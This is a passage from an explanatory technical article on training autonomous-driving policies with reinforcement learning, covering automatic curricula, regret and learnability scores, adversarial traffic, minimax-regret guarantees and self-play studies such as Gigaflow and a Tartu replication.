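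To detect forgetting, a designer has to test the final policy separately under the conditions of each earlier stage. Anzalone and colleagues tested on empty roads but combined the results with those from regular and dense traffic. Saleem and Kim tested their policy on short routes while it was training on them, but tested the final policy only on routes of 100 to 150 m.

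## Letting the policy's results choose the next scenarios

In a hand-set curriculum, the designer sets the order of roads, weather and traffic in advance, even if the policy must pass a test before moving on. In an automatic curriculum, an algorithm chooses the next scenarios based on how the policy did in earlier ones. The usual alternative to an automatic curriculum is domain randomisation, which draws scenarios at random throughout training.

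### What random sampling wastes

Domain randomisation is easy to set up and gives the policy varied practice, but the policy learns little from much of it. If the car reaches its goal every time and the value function predicts this, PPO's advantages are close to zero and the policy hardly changes. The same is true if the car fails every time, unless the reward distinguishes bad failures from worse ones. If a policy has mastered 90% of the scenarios and can't yet solve another 5%, only one random episode in 20 uses a scenario it solves some of the time, where it can learn from the difference between its successes and failures.

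Random draws also rarely produce situations with much structure. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained agents to find a goal among obstacles. Randomly placed blocks almost never form corridors, and agents trained on them failed every trial in a hand-designed labyrinth. Agents trained with an automatic curriculum solved it in 40% of trials. The problem can be worse when several random choices have to fit together. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) paired random room layouts with random tasks, and only 2.7% of the draws were solvable.

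### Scoring what a scenario can still teach

An automatic curriculum typically repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in some scenarios.
2. Score each scenario by how much the policy might still learn from it.
3. Keep the high scorers in a buffer and train on them again.
4. Make small changes to some of them, and score the new versions too.

The methods differ mainly in how they score scenarios. Many start from regret, which is the best possible policy's return in a scenario minus the current policy's return. Regret is zero in a scenario that the policy has mastered, and also in an impossible one, because even the best policy would fail there. Nobody knows the best policy's return, so the algorithm has to estimate it.

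Dennis and colleagues estimated it with a second agent, the antagonist. A third network designed the scenarios and was rewarded according to how far the antagonist outscored the main agent. This setup is hard to train. When Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) tried it on a car-racing game in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, the designer network ended up producing simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and the main agent drove badly even on those.

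Jiang and colleagues obtained better results from two scores that need only the policy's own runs:

- Positive value loss = average over the episode of max(*A*ₜ, 0)
- Maximum Monte Carlo = average over the episode of (*R*max − *V*ₜ)

*A*ₜ is PPO's advantage estimate at step *t*, *V*ₜ is the return the value function predicts, and *R*max is the best return the policy has achieved in that scenario. Positive value loss is therefore high when episodes go better than predicted, and maximum Monte Carlo is high when the policy's best return is well above the value function's current prediction.

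Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, use a simpler score called learnability. If the policy solves a scenario in a fraction *p* of its attempts, then

learnability = *p*(1 − *p*)

The factor *p* is the chance that an attempt produces a success the policy can learn from, and 1 − *p* is how much the success rate can still improve. Their product is largest, at 0.25, when the policy succeeds half the time.

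### A selection round with four scenarios

Suppose a policy solves four scenarios 0%, 50%, 90% and 100% of the time. It earns an undiscounted reward of 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise. For simplicity, the table shows scores calculated only at the start of the episode. The middle columns assume that the value function correctly predicts each scenario's success rate. The last two assume that it cannot distinguish the scenarios and predicts their average success rate, 0.6, for all of them.

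| Solved | True regret | Learnability | Positive value loss, good predictions | Maximum Monte Carlo, good predictions | Positive value loss, poor predictions | Maximum Monte Carlo, poor predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 or 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.4 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.4 |

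With good predictions, all three practical scores rank the half-solved scenario highest. Positive value loss equals learnability, because a success exceeds the prediction by 1 − *p* and happens with probability *p*. With poor predictions, positive value loss ranks the mastered scenario highest, and maximum Monte Carlo gives the mastered and half-solved scenarios the same score.

Rutherford and colleagues found much the same problem in practice. They collected 2,500 random scenarios for a simulated robot that navigates by lidar, with success rates spread evenly from never solved to always solved. Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with the success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability but was so noisy that solved scenarios often scored highly. They suspect that the robot sees too little of its surroundings for the value function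 to predict well, which would also apply to a car with a camera.

Their own method tests the policy on 5,000 random scenarios, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability, and draws half of the training scenarios from these and half at random. After 50 updates, it repeats the search. This method did better than the regret estimates in all four test environments, but it requires extra simulation to find the scenarios.

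Learnability also undervalues some useful scenarios. The 0% scenario scores zero whether it is impossible or merely too hard for now, although its true regret would be 1 in the second case. A scenario in which the car crashes once in 1,000 attempts has a learnability of about 0.001, one 250th of the maximum, and ten test runs would usually show no crash. A curriculum based on learnability is therefore good at making a poor driver competent, but it gives a competent driver little extra practice in the scenarios where it still crashes on rare occasions, which it needs to become safe.

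### Replaying and changing scenarios

The scores then have to become probabilities. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) combines each scenario's score with the time since the policy last drove it. The driving version in *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, by Koprulu, Paz and colleagues, uses ranks so that a few extreme scores cannot dominate:

replay probability = (1 − ρ) × score share + ρ × staleness share

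A scenario's score share is proportional to rank^(−1/β), and its staleness share is proportional to the number of selection rounds since it was last selected. In the example, learnability ranks the 50% scenario first and the 90% scenario second. The other two tie, so we arbitrarily rank the 0% scenario third. With β = 1, the score shares are 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%. With β = 0.1, the top scenario's score share is 99.9%.

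Weighting by staleness keeps scores current by raising the replay probability of scenarios that haven't been run recently. Suppose the policy last drove the mastered scenario nine rounds ago and the other three one round ago. The mastered scenario's staleness share is 9/12, or 75%, so with β = 1 and ρ = 0.3 its replay probability rises from 12% to 31%. If the policy has forgotten how to handle the scenario, its score will rise when it is replayed.

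Replay can only reuse scenarios that random sampling has already found. ACCEL, which Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues introduced in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), also makes small random changes, such as adding a block to a maze, to scenarios the policy has just trained on. It runs the policy in each changed scenario, without training on that run, and keeps the scenario only if its estimated regret is high. The method assumes that similar scenarios have similar regret. In mazes, it started from empty rooms and built up to long, winding paths. The resulting agents solved nearly all the test mazes, compared with less than 80% for replay alone.

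The assumption is less likely to hold in traffic, where moving a parked car by a metre may turn an easy gap into an impossible one. ACCEL can tolerate some of these jumps, since it discards changed scenarios that score badly, but it wastes the simulation used to test them.

### Camera-based driving at CARLA intersections

Abouelazm and colleagues applied ACCEL to driving in their 2025 study of automatic curricula. Their policy receives a 256 × 256 camera image and the car's speed and acceleration. It chooses a target speed and a sideways offset from the lane centre, and the software uses these to compute a short path. The task is to cross intersections without traffic lights, where the car has to negotiate with other drivers.

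They represent each scenario as a graph of points along the road, which keeps random placements on the road. A point can hold the policy's car, another vehicle, an obstacle or nothing, and the links between points show which destinations a vehicle can reach. A generator picks an intersection, a start and a goal, then adds other road users with their own destinations and speeds. An editor makes two random changes to each replayed scenario, such as adding a parked car or changing the goal. The buffer holds 1,000 scenarios, scored by positive value loss. In 80% of rounds the policy trains on scenarios from the buffer, and in the other 20% the generator produces new ones.

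The researchers compared this with domain randomisation and with training on a fixed set of scenarios, using the same network and settings. They tested all three policies at intersections not used in training. Traffic density is the number of road users and obstacles as a share of the maximum.

| Traffic density | Measure | Fixed scenarios | Random scenarios | Automatic curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
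| 50% | Success | 45% | 71% | 80% |
| 50% | Collision | 53% | 29% | 20% |
| 75% | Success | 31% | 55% | 68% |
| 75% | Collision | 67% | 45% | 32% |
| 100% | Success | 16% | 35% | 56% |
| 100% | Collision | 83% | 65% | 44% |

At half traffic density, replacing fixed scenarios with random ones raised the success rate by 26 points, nearly three times the further gain from the curriculum. In full traffic, random sampling added 19 points and the curriculum added another 21. Even so, 44% of the curriculum-trained policy's runs in full traffic ended in a collision, at an average speed of only about 8 km/h.

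It is also unclear why the curriculum did better. Late in training, its scenarios contained more road users than the randomly sampled ones, so the policy had more practice in heavy traffic. Random sampling from equally dense scenarios might have produced some of the same gain. The paper doesn't include that comparison, or repeated training runs to show how much the results vary by chance.

### Replaying recorded traffic at scale

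Koprulu and colleagues compared their automatic curriculum, CL4AD, with simple rules of this kind. Their study, published in August 2026, uses GPUDrive, a fast simulator that runs hundreds of scenes at once, with scenes taken from Waymo's recordings of real traffic. Copies of one policy drive all the controlled vehicles and receive exact positions as input. Each vehicle gets a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and a penalty of 0.75 for colliding or leaving the road. Training lasted 2 billion steps, and the curriculum chose new scenes every 2 million steps.

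With 1,000 training scenes, replay reached 99% success on unseen test scenes a billion steps earlier than random sampling and in 77% less time, which works out to roughly 300 million steps instead of 1.3 billion. Updating the scores took about 1% of the training time. With 10,000 scenes, the best curricula needed over 55% fewer steps than random sampling, and with 80,000 scenes they needed 72% fewer.

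At the largest scale, however, a fixed rule that favoured scenes with many vehicles did as well. The rule needs no scores or updates, because it ranks the scenes once before training. But with 1,000 scenes, replay needed 66% less training than the dense-traffic rule to reach the same success rate, and 40% less than a rule favouring sparse traffic. The best fixed rule therefore depends on the data, and a designer would have to find it by trial. The main advantage of the automatic curriculum is that it worked well at all three dataset sizes.

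It also worked with surprisingly mild prioritisation. At 80,000 scenes, the learnability curriculum used β = 4. The rank formula implies that the top scene is then sampled about 13 times as often as under random sampling, and the lowest-ranked scene still three quarters as often. Koprulu and colleagues found that stronger prioritisation did worse, partly because each large policy update makes many stored scores out of date.

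The choice of score changed which scenes the policy practised. Regret estimates increasingly favoured crowded scenes. Learnability shifted towards scenes with few vehicles because *p* here is the share of vehicles in a scene that reach their goals. One failure among two vehicles gives *p* = 0.5 and a learnability of 0.25, but one failure among 20 gives only 0.0475. A designer who cares about busy junctions should therefore check which scenes the curriculum selects, or calculate learnability for each vehicle separately. Maximum Monte Carlo was the most reliable regret estimate. Positive value loss improved with more scenes, which is consistent with it depending on good predictions.

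The 99% figure is good evidence of faster learning but only weak evidence of safe driving. Waymo withholds most of each test recording, so the goals in the test scenes were only about one second of driving away. A vehicle succeeded if it came within 2 m of its goal, even if it had hit something on the way, because collisions did not end the episode. The researchers counted collisions separately and found them near zero late in training, but one second leaves little time for a collision.

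### Why scenario choice did not make driving more human

Koprulu and colleagues also tried to make the policy drive more like a person. Two of their scores favour scenes in which the policy's path or actions differ most from those of the recorded human drivers. Neither score made the final policy more humanlike than random sampling did, but both sped up training, probably because unusual driving early on is a sign that a scene is hard.

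Koprulu and colleagues compared the policies using Waymo's realism score, on which the human recordings get 0.832. The policy trained by random sampling scored 0.689, and the seven curricula scored between 0.628 and 0.657, although the curriculum policies stayed slightly closer to the recorded positions on average. The largest gap was on the component for leaving the road, where the curricula scored between 0.685 and 0.804, against 0.901 for random sampling. Koprulu and colleagues attribute the lower realism to the curricula straying further than random sampling from the mix of scenes in the data. But human drivers seldom leave the road, so the lower scores on that component probably also mean that the curriculum policies left it more often.

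The choice of scenes affects where the policy practises, but the reward determines what it learns there, so a designer who wants humanlike driving has to reward it. GPUDrive's reward, for example, has no terms for comfort, speed limits or smooth lane changes. If the car can reach its goal by cutting across a verge with little loss of reward, more practice may simply make it better at doing that.

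### Faster learning or a better policy

In Koprulu and colleagues' experiments, the curriculum mainly made training faster, since random sampling also reached 99% success, but later. Versions of the curriculum with faster or slower selection and a smaller buffer all converged to the same success rate after about 730 million steps.

The CARLA results look more like a lasting improvement, but the gap was shrinking when training stopped. These are the success rates of Abouelazm and colleagues' policies during training:

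| Updates | Random, 75% density | Curriculum, 75% density | Random, 100% density | Curriculum, 100% density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 25% | 58% | 12% | 50% |
| 1.5 million | 39% | 65% | 29% | 51% |
| 2 million | 55% | 68% | 35% | 56% |

The curriculum had a higher success rate after 1 million updates than random sampling had after 2 million, so it needed at most half as many updates to reach the same rate. The reduction in simulation is probably smaller, since the curriculum also has to run scenarios just to score them. At 75% density, the curriculum's lead fell from 33 points to 13, and random sampling gained 12 points in the last 250,000 updates, so random sampling might have caught up with more training. In full traffic, random sampling improved less steadily, and a lasting gap is more plausible.

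Results outside road driving suggest when a curriculum can raise final performance. In Jiang and colleagues' racing game, replay produced better drivers than random sampling on 20 tracks copied from Formula One after the same 5 million steps. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, where hardly any random draws were solvable, replay ended with far better results than random sampling. Adding mutations made learning faster at first but led to about the same final result as replay alone. The gain from a curriculum is likely to last when random sampling almost never produces the situations that matter, but a curriculum mostly saves time when random sampling produces them regularly.

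### Adversarial traffic that the car can survive

Random sampling rarely produces dangerous encounters, so adversarial training creates them by making another vehicle try to cause a crash. An attacker with no other aim can make the task impossible, for instance by ramming the car from the next lane. Dennis and colleagues showed this with a simulated hopping robot. When they removed the limits on the attacker's strength, the attacker drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training.

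Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, try to keep the attacks survivable. A motion-prediction model proposes 32 paths for one vehicle near the policy's car. A rule-based expert, which knows the other vehicles' future movements exactly, then tries to drive through each resulting scene. A scene counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of the route. The researchers fine-tune the motion-prediction model to prefer solvable paths to unsolvable ones. In their test, the number of unsolvable scenes fell from 606 to 20, but the attacks remained dangerous, with the average minimum time to collision staying at about 0.58 seconds.

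A second network predicts the current policy's chance of success, *p*, in each scene from the policy's reactions to 149 standard situations and to moments from earlier runs. The algorithm then selects scenes in proportion to 1 − *p*. For the four scenarios in the earlier example, the weights would be 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and every scene is solvable, 1 − *p* equals the true regret. If some scenes are not solvable, the algorithm keeps selecting scenes that no driver could survive, so this method needs the expert's filter. Learnability would give such scenes a weight of zero.

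Mei and colleagues trained policies on 382 recorded scenes and tested them on 98 others, with normal traffic and with an attacking vehicle.

| Training scenes | Selection | Crashes, normal traffic | Crashes, adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | Random | 18.7% | 40.3% |
| Ordinary attacks | Random | 16.0% | 35.8% |
| Solvable attacks | Random | 14.8% | 33.3% |
| Solvable attacks | Past results | 14.9% | 35.0% |
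| Solvable attacks | Predicted success | 11.8% | 31.4% |

Making the attacks solvable helped only a little, which is unsurprising because 96% of them already were. Choosing scenarios by past results did no better than choosing them at random, and Mei and colleagues argue that such results go out of date as the policy changes. Choosing them by predicted success reduced crashes in normal traffic by another 3 percentage points, or about three of the 98 test scenes. The standard deviations between training runs were around 2 points, so the improvement is plausible but not firmly established. The best policy still crashed in nearly a third of the adversarial scenes.

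The full method also needed 40.6% fewer steps than training on ordinary attacks to bring the crash rate in normal traffic below 16%. This figure depends heavily on the chosen threshold, because training on ordinary attacks ended at 15.95% and fell below 16% only after 950,000 of its million steps. The step count also appears to exclude preparation, which includes running the expert and training the network that predicts success.

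### What a minimax-regret guarantee would promise

Regret-based methods often come with a claim of guaranteed robustness. It rests on treating training as a game in which one player chooses scenarios to maximise the policy's regret, and the policy tries to minimise it. Dennis and colleagues proved that if the game reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, the policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret:

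π* = the policy π that minimises [the largest regret of π in any scenario]

Such a policy succeeds in every scenario where success is possible, provided that some single policy can do this and that the reward separates success from failure widely enough. The gap between the worst success and the best failure must be larger than the spread of returns among successes, and larger than the spread among failures. A reward of 1 for a safe arrival and 0 for anything else meets this requirement. CaRL's reward would not, because a car that crashes 99% of the way along its route gets 98 of the 100 points. A policy with low regret under that reward could still crash just before the end of every trip.

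No driving experiment described here meets the requirements of the proof. The proof requires the scenario chooser to use true regret, but real curricula use estimates, which can rank a mastered scenario above a half-solved one. It also requires training to reach an equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues stress that their theory doesn't show that training ever will, and in practice training stops when the budget runs out. Abouelazm and colleagues' policies were still changing after 2 million updates.

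Ordinary replay weakens the promise further by training partly on random scenarios. Jiang and colleagues proved that, even at equilibrium, the policy's worst-case regret may then exceed the optimum by as much as

2 × range of returns × share of training on random scenarios

If returns run from 0 to 1 and half of the training is random, the excess could be as large as 1. That is already the largest possible regret, so the guarantee rules nothing out. Their remedy is to use random scenarios only for scoring and to train only on replayed ones, as in ACCEL and the work of Abouelazm and colleagues. Koprulu and colleagues train on every scenario they sample.

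Even a perfect minimax-regret policy can drive poorly. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a T-shaped maze in which the agent cannot see which arm hides the goal. The agent has to guess, earning 1 for the correct arm and −1 for the wrong one, so its regret averages 1. In ordinary mazes, which it could learn to solve, its regret is at most 0.9. A chooser that maximises regret will therefore keep presenting the T-shaped mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn, and neglect the others.

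Traffic has the same structure. Two streets may look identical to the car, but in one of them a child is about to step out from behind a parked van. The car cannot drive at the best speed for both, so some regret always remains. Beukman and colleagues propose solving the game in rounds, holding the policy's behaviour fixed in the worst scenarios before moving on to the rest. They present their algorithm only as a proof of concept. Replay based on staleness is a cruder protection that occasionally brings back neglected scenarios.

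The guarantee also covers only the scenarios that the generator can produce. Abouelazm and colleagues' generator includes no pedestrians or cyclists, so the guarantee would not cover encounters with them even if training achieved true minimax regret.

Rutherford and colleagues suggest measuring worst-case performance directly. They draw 10,000 random solvable scenarios, run the policy ten times in each, and select the fraction with the lowest success rates. They then rerun the policy in those scenarios and report only the new results, because some scenarios will have had low success rates by chance. This estimates the policy's performance on the selected scenarios, and a designer can calculate it for any policy, whether or not its training reached an equilibrium.

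## Training in traffic driven by copies of the policy

In most of the training described so far, fixed rules or recordings control the other vehicles, so the traffic stays the same however well the policy learns to drive. In self-play, copies of the policy drive the other vehicles, so every update to the network changes how every vehicle drives. CL4AD also trains this way, but an algorithm picks its scenes. The projects below rely on the traffic becoming harder on its own.

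### How the traffic becomes harder

At first, all the cars drive almost at random. Once they can stay on the road, they start to meet at junctions, form queues and compete for gaps, without a designer having to set these problems up. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues followed this progression in their simulator, Gigaflow (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). In one test, an obstruction narrowed several motorway lanes to one, and the same policy drove every car. After 100 million steps of training, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions, but only those on the right got through. After 10 billion, cars from the left lane sometimes merged, and after 100 billion, every car got through reliably.

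Self-play is best known from games such as Go, where a stronger opponent always makes the game harder. Drivers all want to avoid a crash, so a more skilful driver nearby can instead make driving easier, for example by braking whenever the policy cuts in, and the policy may come to depend on this. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, also warn that copies can settle on conventions that work among themselves but not with people. For example, copies that all drive on the wrong side of the road can avoid hitting each other.

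### Drawing each driver's weights at random

Gigaflow makes the copies less predictable through reward conditioning. At the start of an episode, each simulated driver gets its own random penalty weights. The reward function uses these weights to score the driver, and the network receives them as input, so one network learns to drive under many combinations of weights.

In Gigaflow, a driver earns 1 point for reaching a waypoint and loses *w* + 0.1*v* points for a collision at *v* m/s, where the weight *w* lies between 0 and 3. At 10 m/s, the most reckless driver loses 1 point for a crash and the most cautious loses 4. Suppose that squeezing through a gap gives a driver a 70% chance of reaching one more waypoint and a 30% chance of crashing at that speed. The expected reward is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points for the reckless driver, who goes, and 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5 points for the cautious driver, who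 waits.

Drivers do not see each other's reward weights, so the policy has to allow for both types of driver. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also vary the size and handling of the vehicles. Up to 5% of drivers occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply at random moments. After training, a designer can choose cautious reward weights without retraining the network.

Two later studies tested whether the weights change how the cars drive. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, Tartu) found that 49% of collisions involved a car with a collision weight below 0.1, although only 19% of randomly chosen pairs would include one. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) changed one weight at a time. Cutting the collision penalty to a tenth raised the collision rate from 3.7% to 4.9%, and removing the comfort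 penalty raised comfort violations from 0.62 to 5.12 per episode. But cutting the weight for lane alignment almost a hundredfold changed nothing, so a designer cannot assume that every weight affects the behavior it is named for.

### A trillion steps in ten days

Gigaflow trains on eight CARLA maps, which the software stretches, skews and mirrors into 128 variants. It runs 38,400 simulated worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users whose starting points and destinations are random. The full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight GPUs. At the quoted cost of less than $5 per million km, that comes to under $8,000.

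The algorithm is PPO, modified to discard samples whose advantages are close to zero. Most moments in traffic produce such samples because they are uneventful and the value function predicts them well. Discarding these samples, about 80% of the total, more than doubled the training speed. Unlike an automatic curriculum, which selects promising scenarios, this filter selects promising moments after the cars have driven them.

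The discount factor is 0.999 per 0.3-second step, so a crash 30 seconds ahead keeps 90% of its weight. With a factor of 0.99 and 0.1-second steps, it would keep only 5%. Red lights last at most 10 seconds in training, because a longer wait might make running the light worthwhile.

Like every other policy in this section, Gigaflow's uses privileged input instead of camera images. It receives the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby road users, the shape of the road and the state of the traffic lights. During training, it receives data on only the 20 nearest road users, but these can include ones hidden behind a parked van, because the simulator does not model occlusion.

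### Three million kilometres among cautious copies

The figure of more than 3 million km between incidents (collisions or departures from the road) comes from a separate simulated test in which the policy drove all 50 cars in each world. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues gave every driver cautious weights, removed the random disturbances to the cars' movement and used CARLA's regular traffic lights. They also raised the decision rate from about 3 a second to 15 and gave each driver a slightly exaggerated size for its own car. The cars averaged just under 20 km/h, so 3 million km equals about 17.5 years of simulated driving.

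For comparison, the researchers cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for American drivers, and one crash per 24,800 km in a study of San Francisco. But human drivers share the road with people who are drunk, distracted or in a hurry, while each car in the test was surrounded by 49 cautious copies of itself. The result is strong evidence that the copies coordinate well with each other, but much weaker evidence of how often the policy would crash among other kinds of drivers.

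The policy rarely crashes even though the reward is lenient. A trip with three waypoints and a destination earns about 4 points, and the most cautious driver loses 4 for a crash at 10 m/s. If a crash ends the trip, the penalty formula from Knox and colleagues puts the indifference point at one crash per trip length. The policy drives millions of times further than that between crashes because avoiding a crash rarely means giving up a waypoint. Usually the car only has to brake and lose a second or two. A lenient penalty matters most when safety and progress conflict, as when an obstacle permanently blocks the road.

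### Benchmarks without benchmark training

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also tested a single policy on several benchmarks without training it on any of them. The other vehicles followed each benchmark's own rules.

| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Best earlier method in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard 1.0 routes | 93 | 90 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 92 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 83 |
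| nuPlan, reactive traffic | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax (Waymo recordings) | 99.2 | At most 94.3 |

(The CARLA figures for the earlier method, a rule-based planner with privileged input, come from the Gigaflow team's own runs. The team also devised the Waymax score. Longest6 is an older test than the longest6 v2 on which CaRL scored 64.)

The CARLA results show that the policy can handle unfamiliar traffic, but they aren't evidence that it can handle unfamiliar streets, because it trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps. The nuPlan and Waymo streets were new to it, but those scenes last only 8 to 14 seconds.

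Few of the collisions seem to have been the policy's fault. The researchers reviewed all 15 collisions in the 1,118 nuPlan scenes and attributed nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four to pedestrians who walked into the car, and two to other vehicles running red lights. They judged five of the 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes to be avoidable. They were assessing their own policy, but they published the videos.

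Jaeger and colleagues came close to such scores on nuPlan without self-play, by training one car among rule-based vehicles. They estimate that they needed a similar amount of computation, since their simulator was slower.

### Rebuilding the method for Tartu

Sisask and colleagues tried a similar approach on a small budget, aiming to drive on the real streets of Tartu. Their map has 436 km of lanes. Each episode lasts 20 to 40 seconds and covers an area of 200 × 200 m, with 32 vehicles, extra parked cars and pedestrians who follow fixed paths. The reward is close to Gigaflow's. In the table, *w* is a weight that each driver draws at random.

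| Event | Gigaflow | Tartu |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint | 1 | 0.25 |
| Collision at *v* m/s | −(*w* + 0.1*v*), *w* from 0 to 3 | −*w*(1 + 0.1*v*), *w* from 0 to 1 |
| Leaving the road | −*w*, from 0 to 3 | −*w*(1 + 0.1*v*), *w* from 0 to 1 |
| Crossing a stop line on red | −*w*, from 0 to 1 | −*w*, from 0 to 1 |
| Harsh driving, per step | −*w* for each limit exceeded, *w* from 0 to 0.1 | −*w*, from 0 to 0.01 |
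| Position in the lane | Small reward near a preferred line, up to 0.5 m off centre | The same, up to 0.3 m off centre |
| Direction | Small reward for following the lane, penalty for driving against it | The same |
| Moving at 2.5 m/s or more | Small reward | Small reward |
| Reversing | Small penalty | None |
| Each step while moving | Tiny penalty | None |

In Tartu, a collision ends a car's drive only if the car's collision weight is at least 0.5. Tartu's strictest collision penalty is harsher than Gigaflow's relative to the reward for progress. At 10 m/s, it equals the reward for eight waypoints, compared with four in Gigaflow.

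The researchers trained two networks. The Deep Sets network condenses each group of objects into a short summary and has a memory. The Transformer compares all the objects with each other but takes only the current moment as input. For the tests, they set the penalty weights to their maximum. The last three columns give the CARLA benchmark's infraction rates, where lower is better.

| Routes | Policy | Driving score | Route completion | Vehicle collisions | Red lights | Stop signs |
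|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 | Deep Sets | 30 | 56% | 0.16 | 1.18 | 0.55 |
| Leaderboard 1.0 | Transformer | 29 | 84% | 0.02 | 2.20 | 0.73 |
| Leaderboard 1.0 | Gigaflow | 93 | 97% | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| LAV | Deep Sets | 27 | 52% | 0.10 | 1.12 | 1.91 |
| LAV | Transformer | 17 | 80% | 0.04 | 3.66 | 2.13 |
| LAV | Gigaflow | 99 | 99% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Longest6 | Deep Sets | 18 | 36% | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
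| Longest6 | Transformer | 23 | 67% | 0.10 | 2.82 | 0.64 |
| Longest6 | Gigaflow | 92 | 99% | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The Transformer hit other vehicles about as rarely as Gigaflow's policy. It lost most of its points at traffic lights and stop signs, and others by failing to finish routes. The Tartu policies took a wrong turn in 45% of runs and got stuck in 17%. In one kind of deadlock, the car pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming vehicle. Both braked, and then neither moved. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies rely too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate.

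### The oncoming lane and the stop signs

Sisask and colleagues reviewed 110 of the Transformer's red-light violations. In about 84% of them, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red but was not yet fully inside the junction. CARLA counts this as a violation, but the training simulator does not.

The other 16%, or about 18 cases, were due to a loophole. In the training simulator, a stop line spans only the lane that enters the junction, and the penalty applies only to a car that touches the line while the light is red. The policy learned to swerve into the oncoming lane, pass the end of the line and cross the junction on red. At the weights used for testing, the penalty is 1 point for touching the line and about 0.25 points a second for driving against the traffic, so any detour shorter than four seconds incurs a smaller penalty. This loophole is more dangerous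 than the green-light one, which only kept a car standing still.

Sisask and colleagues suggest an additional penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red. As far as they can tell, Gigaflow models traffic lights in much the same way, and they do not know why its policy committed so few violations.

The stop-sign violations have a simpler cause. The Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from give-way signs, so the researchers treated them all as give-way signs and included no penalty for driving past. They watched recordings of 117 violations:

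- In 62%, there was no other vehicle at the junction, or none that the car had to give way to.
- In 24%, the car did stop for another vehicle, but before or after the sign.
- In 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

Most of these violations were therefore harmless, although CARLA deducts the same amount for each. But the policy was not following the rules of priority. In 63 staged encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road, there were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of them. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed which car went first in only one encounter.

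The policy turned from the correct lane in 127 of 128 tests, but it stopped for only 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crossing. When a pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped in 14% of cases, drove past behind them in 71% and cut in front of them in 15%. Copies can learn a traffic rule when obeying it helps them reach their waypoints, but this reward gave them no incentive to wait for pedestrians.

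### Map, model size and compute

| | Gigaflow | Tartu, Deep Sets | Tartu, Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training maps | 128 variants of CARLA maps | Tartu | Tartu |
| Parameters | 6 million | 596,000 | 638,000 |
| Simulated driving | 9,500 years | 630 years | 57 years |
| Hardware | 8 A100 GPUs, about 10 days | 1 B200 GPU, 8–10 days | 1 B200 GPU, 8–10 days |

The maps gave Gigaflow an advantage in CARLA. Sisask and colleagues suspect that their policies stopped in the middle of tight turns because Tartu has few such turns. But the streets in Waymax were new to both teams' policies, and the Transformer still collided in 2.20% of scenes there, compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow.

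Model size is harder to judge. Half of Gigaflow's parameters belong to a separate value network, so its driving network is about five times the size of the Tartu networks. Larger networks made little difference in Sisask and colleagues' preliminary experiments, though they might make a larger difference with more training.

The largest gap is in experience, since the Transformer had only 0.6% as much as Gigaflow. More experience would probably help, but it isn't enough by itself. Deep Sets had 11 times as much as the Transformer, yet it completed less of its routes and its collision rate in Waymax was about twice as high. More training also can't teach a policy to stop at signs that the reward ignores, and it may make the policy better at exploiting the gap beside the stop line. No experiment changed the map, the network and the amount of training one at a time, so how much each contributed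 is unknown.

### More self-play, unfamiliar drivers

Distelzweig and colleagues tested whether more self-play prepares a policy for drivers unlike itself. They trained policies for 100 billion steps and tested them at intervals on 1,000 busy scenes from Waymo's recordings. A policy trained with a simple reward caused almost no collisions among copies of itself at any stage. Its rate of at-fault collisions was about ten times higher among cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard set of rules for keeping a safe distance. That higher rate did not fall steadily with training. Adding reward terms for comfort and lane-keeping widened the gap.

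The benchmark's overall score shows the same pattern. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. The policy with the simple reward scored 59 among copies of itself, 45 among rule-based cars and 37 among replayed human drivers. Surprisingly, it scored lower among cautious drivers (40) than among aggressive ones (46). Cars that keep yielding can block the road, so a robust policy needs training with cautious drivers as well as aggressive ones.

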